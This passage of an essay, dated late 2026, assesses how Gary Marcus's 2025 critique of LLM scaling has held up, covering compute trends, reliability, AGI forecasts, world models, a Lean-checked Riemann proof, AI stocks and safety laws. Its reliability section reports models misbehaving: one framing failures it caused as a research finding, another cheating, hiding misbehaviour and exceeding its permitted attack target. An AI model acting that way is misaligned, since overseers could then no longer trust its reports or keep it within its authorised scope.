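Epoch AI had forecast that OpenAI would return to bigger training runs with GPT-6, and the available evidence was consistent with that. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, called Astra the first "Stargate" model, after OpenAI's giant data-centre project. Epoch's *Our latest work* also reported that OpenAI's spending on compute was tripling every year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and data centres from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

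None of this shows how large any training run was. The spending also pays for experiments and serving customers, and a company can use a new data centre for any of these. At Astra's launch, OpenAI jointly credited years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Leading labs have generally kept their training compute secret since GPT-4, so outsiders can't tell precisely how much each factor contributed. Epoch's forecast probably came true, but the evidence is circumstantial.

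There is better evidence that post-training mattered. The top score on Epoch AI's index began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and labs turned to reinforcement learning. Epoch found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because a computer can check the answers. A larger general model would presumably have raised scores more evenly across subjects. Progress didn't accelerate in the same way on a test that gave models no outside tools, although Epoch had too little early data to be sure.

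Compute spent at answering time is a third possible source, but it can't account for everything. On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from "low" to "max" lifted its score from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the other harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none".

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports the other result, that Astra's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers' median forecast had been that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra's ability to reason internally had improved a great deal. Greater size may be the reason, but Latent Space also described Astra as "lightly looped", which suggests that it passes information through some of the same layers more than once. This design would let a model take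 more internal steps without being larger, and Astra's biggest gains were on tasks that need many steps in sequence.

Bigger pre-training runs may explain the new models' gains, but better methods could also explain much of the improvement. By the end of 2026, labs had put far more compute into LLMs, divided it differently, and got much better models, so the broader impression the essay left, that adding compute had stopped being worthwhile, looks wrong.

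### Are the models reliable yet?

Marcus's examples of unreliability were elementary errors such as miscounting, illegal chess moves and invented facts. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) wrote that the newest models' weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He had Fable 5.2 recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on 35 major works. He and other AI models checked it and found no major errors. But the first version was dull, and the model wrote confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It did not notice these faults by itself, but fixed each one within minutes of being told.

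That is one early user's experience and doesn't give a rate of hallucination. Marcus still disagreed in September. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) lists "not make stuff up" first among the things that people can usually do and machines still struggle with.

Tests of real work support Marcus more than the benchmarks do. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and that every piece of work would have needed revision. In one experiment Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was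 testing. Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

Epoch's test will tend to make AI look worse than it is, because Epoch removes tasks once models can do them. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making, which Fable 5.1 usually got right the first time and which Epoch now partly automates. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of freelance projects that AI agents complete well enough for a client to accept, have risen quickly. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. An agent using Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

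Models fall furthest short on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, went further and used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about ordinary work. Extrapolating METR's trend gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability on 1 September. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes. This exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation for the best models; comparing the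 same models gave ratios of 33 and 41. Another objection, which Naam discusses, is that staff may give AI some tasks that nobody could complete. But METR itself says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones.

Since the essay, another kind of unreliability has become more important, in which a capable model ignores its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol did this when it cheated, and METR noted that it also concealed misbehaviour. In a later OpenAI test, Sol went beyond the target it had permission to attack in 48% of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards, while Astra did so in none. This is a real improvement, but the evidence is one test built by the company that sells the model.

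Marcus's claim that LLMs are unreliable therefore still holds for long or open-ended work without supervision. But the blunders his essay lists as evidence are now a poor guide to what the best models can do.

### Has AGI arrived?

When OpenAI unveiled Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, wrote, "Welcome to the AGI era." ARC Prize, whose test produced the most striking result, said it was "not claiming" Astra was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Mollick used an easier definition, an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judged Fable 5.2 "almost" there. The essay's standard for AGI was an AI as smart and flexible as *any* human expert. A model that can't yet do the ordinary work of a research institute doesn't meet that standard.

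In an interview published around the start of September 2026, Sam Altman told TIME that a year earlier he had not thought superintelligence was a short-term prospect, but that now it might be. Marcus quoted the remark scornfully, since only thirteen months before it Altman had been comparing GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert. The remark supports Marcus more than he seems to have noticed. If Altman was telling the truth, then when the essay appeared, the head of OpenAI privately agreed with Marcus that superintelligence was not imminent. But if so, Altman also changed his mind over the following year.

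Later models did not change Marcus's view of how near AGI is. At the end of 2024, he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. In September 2026, Marcus put the number achieved at "approximately zero", and a day later he said he knew of no success on any of them. That now looks too harsh, because one task is to turn ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check, and several of that autumn's AI results in mathematics came with computer-checked proofs. AI is still a long way from doing eight of the tasks, however.

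Forecast dates for AGI have moved closer but also spread further apart. Elon Musk predicted in August that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027; in 2024 he had expected AI smarter than any human by about the end of 2025. *METR Time Horizons* projects broadly human-level AI, and then something better, in 2028 or 2029 if the present pace continues. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in November that he had changed his mind, largely because of progress in mathematics, and now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Marcus's range of 2033 to 2040 is later than most of these forecasts, but not unusually late.

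Marcus was almost certainly right if "by 2027" meant the start of that year, which is less than four weeks away. If it meant the end, his prediction has another year to run and looks less safe than it did in 2025. Mowshowitz would have bet heavily in 2025 against AGI in 2027, but in November 2026 he wrote that AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued.

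## Were the essay's remedies and its warning to investors borne out?

Marcus also recommended alternatives to scaling to researchers and warned investors that they had bet too heavily on it. His research advice is harder to judge than his forecasts, because by late 2026 LLMs were doing several of the things he had recommended but had apparently learned most of them in training, which he had doubted would be enough.

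### World models and chess

Marcus argued that many of the failings of LLMs arise because they don't extract proper world models from their training data, and he used chess as an example. Chess has few rules, and a player who keeps track of the pieces has no reason to break them. A model that has read a huge number of games and still moves a rook through a pawn has presumably learned which moves tend to follow which, without keeping track of the board.

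The complaint was fair when he made it. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science contests, held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose LLMs. A model forfeited a game if it failed four times in a row to produce a legal move. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, forfeited all four of its games against OpenAI's o3 this way.

But Marcus went too far when he wrote that models make illegal moves "no matter how many games they've been trained on". The researcher Adam Karvonen trained a small language model only on written records of chess games, and reported in 2024 that more than 99% of its moves were legal. He could also read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, so it had formed a model of the board without anyone building one in.

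A model that plays a legal move 99.8% of the time still has about an 8% chance ($1-0.998^{40}$) of making at least one illegal move in a 40-move game. No human expert breaks the rules that often, so part of Marcus's point holds even for a model trained only on chess.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to discover for themselves, so the newest models probably follow a chess game far better than those of 2025 did. A count of illegal moves over many complete chess games would be better evidence than this inference from other games.

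### Astra's symbolic notes

Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's staff read the reasoning in 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found a common failure, which they call "True Local Effect, False World Model". A model would work out what one action did but get the rules of the whole game wrong.

Astra did much better. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", writing the mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. In one game it recorded the level, the direction a hub was pointing and the lengths of several mechanisms, and listed which control performed which operation. These notes resemble the mental file that Marcus said a reader of a novel keeps on each character.

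Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called the finding "*extraordinarily* vindicating". The finding supports his view that a system reasons better about a new situation when it represents the situation explicitly, but it counts against his view that LLMs would not do this without a different approach. OpenAI credited its training work for Astra and did not mention a symbolic component. Marcus complained, correctly, that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so nobody outside OpenAI can rule out such a component.

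His question about robustness has a partial answer. In July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described what happened when GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official software, but Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. Evidently a model could understand a game and then lose track of it when the software discarded its reasoning. Astra depends less on the extra memory than Sol did, but its score still drops by more than a third without it. Its mediocre results on Epoch AI's office tasks suggest that it often can't write equally good rules for a business or a hospital, where goals are vague and it can't start over as it can in a game.

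### Built-in knowledge

Marcus argued for building an understanding of time, space and causality into machines because people start with some core knowledge, which organises what they learn afterwards. A machine with a similar start might learn more from its data. He cited Verses AI, a company working on physical and perceptual understanding in video games.

The ARC games are a useful test here because François Chollet, who devised the series, restricted them to the kind of core knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants, such as objects and simple geometry. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, nobody built this knowledge into Astra, so it must have learned enough of it from data.

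One entrant in ARC Prize's 2026 contest, Reki, built knowledge into a program by adding hard-coded rules about where to click to Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight LLM. According to ARC Prize, the rules gave priority to small, rare-coloured, button-like shapes and stopped the program from clicking on a type of object if earlier clicks on that type had never changed anything. Small teams with little compute have good reason to add such rules.

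So a machine can play these games well without innate core knowledge. Marcus could still be right that building it in would save a great deal of data. A child learns about objects from far less experience than an LLM needs, and Astra's success provides little evidence about that kind of efficiency.

### Fast and slow thinking

Marcus criticized LLMs for using one mechanism for everything, when people have both quick intuition and slow deliberation. His comparison with Kahneman has held up in one respect, since slow thinking helps Astra greatly. It can complete only much shorter tasks when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning.

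But the same network does both kinds. Developers got the slow kind by training an LLM to write many steps before answering, and did not need to attach a separate logical system. Marcus had expected this division of labour to come from a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic AI. The strongest example of such a hybrid so far comes from mathematics.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, concerns prime numbers. As Aaronson (2026) describes it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the number of primes up to $n$ never differs by much more than $\sqrt{n}$ from the number expected if each number $x$ were prime at random with probability $1/\ln x$. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines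 of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have done it alone. The collaboration also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formalised mathematics that hundreds of people or more had built over several years. Biology, business and robotics have no comparable library. Marcus compared the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, an amazing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

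Marcus is right about the human guidance and about how unusual mathematics is. His comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because IBM's engineers built that machine only to play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and essays. Marcus also objected that the proof was 250,000 pages long and "hardly elegant", but that objection was soon out of date. Within a week, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196*, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, or about 1,100 pages at the original number of lines per page. The shorter proof does not necessarily offer more insight, however.

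Lean's role in the work supports Marcus more than he pointed out. Aaronson observed that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted so far, while several without one had. Similar models were thus much more dependable when a symbolic program checked their work. This is probably the best evidence for Marcus's neurosymbolic proposal since the essay appeared.

### What counts as neurosymbolic?

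Marcus applies the word more widely than this. At a software conference in 2026, he said that the big AI companies had quietly adopted symbolic methods while saying publicly that scaling alone would work, according to a summary of the talk, Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which conventional software lets an LLM search files, edit them and run tests. He also listed the breakthroughs he thought AGI still required, including better world models and the ability to derive structured representations from raw data, and expected them to take at least a decade. Astra's game notes look like a partial case of both, which makes it hard for him to call them a vindication and still expect those breakthroughs to take that long.

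People who credit scaling and training can answer that the symbols in these examples came from learning. Nobody gave Astra its shorthand, and Claude wrote the Lean code. A person who does a sum on paper also uses symbols, but the ability to use them is in the person. On this view, LLMs have absorbed symbolic methods by learning to write logic and code when useful, and Marcus is taking credit for a success of the method he criticised.

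The Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, fits this view well. In 2024 Google DeepMind's entry worked partly in Lean, after people had translated the problems by hand, and reached silver-medal level. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, reaching gold-medal level. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. Within a year, a less symbolic approach had overtaken a more symbolic one. Marcus's essay, published about six weeks after the 2025 results, did not mention this.

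Yet the Riemann proof went back to Lean because no referee can read 17.4 million lines, whereas an Olympiad proof is only a few pages long and judges can read it themselves. A mechanical checker is more useful the longer an AI's chain of reasoning gets, at least in fields where someone can build one.

Marcus predicted that neurosymbolic AI "may well eclipse pure scaling" by the end of the decade. If every LLM that writes code or calls a calculator counts as neurosymbolic, the prediction came true before he made it, because ChatGPT could run its own code in 2023. The prediction is testable only if the term excludes symbols that a model has learned to write and general-purpose tools such as a command line. It should cover only systems in which designers supplied a symbolic component that does an essential part of the reasoning or checking.

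One can test whether a component is essential by removing it and measuring how much worse the system does with the same compute. Reki made each of the contest entry's features easy to switch off for this reason. By this standard, Alpöge's work with Lean probably qualifies, and the Olympiad models of 2025 and Astra's notes don't. Claude Code is borderline because the model does most of the reasoning but couldn't edit files without the surrounding software. "Pure scaling" also needs a definition. If it means relying on larger training runs alone, no leading company now does it, so surpassing it would not be a great achievement.

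### Revenue, spending and share prices

Just before the essay appeared, the economist Torsten Slok calculated that data-centre investment had added as much to US growth in the first half of 2025 as consumer spending had (Fortune, 2025). Data-centre spending then rose much further. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, reported quarterly revenue of about $47 billion a week before the essay and, in November 2026, more than $100 billion for the first time. But Nvidia's revenue is largely a cost to AI companies and their suppliers, so it doesn't show that AI itself is profitable.

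Anthropic's accounts are more relevant. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 but that it lost $42 billion. Compute can't account for most of the loss, because Anthropic's 2026 spending on chips and data centres and the growth rate that Epoch AI reported imply that it spent only about $9 billion on compute in 2025. Accounting charges may explain much of the rest. Still, the loss was very large for a company whose sales were growing so fast.

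Share prices generally rose for most of the period, but Oracle's fell. In September 2025 Marcus had called the excitement over Oracle's deal with OpenAI "peak bubble", and by mid-November 2026 the company's shares had fallen by about 61%. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose from about 6,450 on the day of the Times essay to a record on 6 October 2026. Over the next six weeks it fell by more than 11%, a loss of roughly $8 trillion, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*.

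The fall began with doubts about whether AI spending would earn a return. It worsened on 12 November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal. His departure mattered beyond Nvidia because the company funds much of the AI industry that buys its chips, as Hindustan Times explained in *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). The Democrats' sweeping victory in the midterm elections also led investors to expect more resistance to data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026). The economist Julia Coronado also cited interest rates and AI-driven cybersecurity problems in a broadcast summarised in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Nvidia's 30% bounce is built on shaky ground* (2026).

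On 13 November, Marcus (2026) wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that the losses "sure look like a bubble popping to me", though he admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". Three days later he published *Game over, man?* (2026), subtitled "Sure looks like the bubble has finally popped". He doubted that Anthropic would find it easy to sell shares to the public that week.

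On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares, sold at $83, briefly rose to almost $115, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed at $97. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) puts the closing value at $1.3 trillion, but the share count implied by CBS's figure would make it about $1.7 trillion. Marcus had written that Anthropic would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion, so he was right by the first figure and a little low by the second.

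Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after President Trump intervened, and the S&P 500 regained about $3 trillion in a day. AI shares fell again the next day, according to Choe's *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (2026), and Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price that week. They were back at $102 by 30 November, according to Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 closed at 7,401 on 2 December. That was roughly 5% below its October record and 15% above its level on the day of the essay.

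Marcus's announcement was therefore premature for the market as a whole, though it fits Oracle and the data-centre company CoreWeave, which had lost more than half its value in six months. In the essay, he had called GPT-5 "bad news" for investors who had bet heavily on AI, but those who put money into Anthropic that week have done very well so far. The day before the essay appeared, Anthropic announced that it had raised money at a valuation of $183 billion, about a seventh of the lower figure for its first day of trading.

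### Valuations and technology

A fall in share prices is weak evidence of whether a technology works. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis became public on the day the S&P 500 closed in a correction, more than 10% below its peak. Marcus quoted the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the problem doesn't help anyone "negotiate a contract better".

Marcus's economic argument also applies if the models are good. Marcus reasons that the companies train similar models on similar data, so none can keep a technical lead and they have to compete on price. Meanwhile, training is getting more expensive, and the Claude 5.5 family alone reportedly cost $10 billion. The companies then make no profit even if sales grow, and Nvidia can't keep selling chips forever to customers who make no money from them. The problem gets worse if every company's models improve at about the same speed,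 because customers get better AI for less money and shareholders get little of the benefit.

This is a stronger argument than the one in the Times, which tied the investors' troubles to GPT-5's shortcomings, but it hasn't been tested yet. Marcus says that none of the leading AI start-ups has been demonstrably profitable, except Anthropic in one quarter when, he claims, Musk heavily subsidized it. A few years of steady profits, unlike a rise in share prices, would refute him.

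### The laws that followed

Marcus's essay called for legislation on misinformation, deepfakes, "A.I. slop", cybercrime, copyright infringement, mental health and energy use. The main American AI laws since then focus instead on the safety of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes developers of these models publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for such reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

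These laws are mainly about catastrophes. SB 53, for example, covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Among the harms Marcus lists, only the worst cybercrime would qualify. A separate California law from October 2025 addresses part of the mental-health problem by requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Lawmakers may address energy use next, since politicians who campaigned against data centres will take control of Congress early in 2027.
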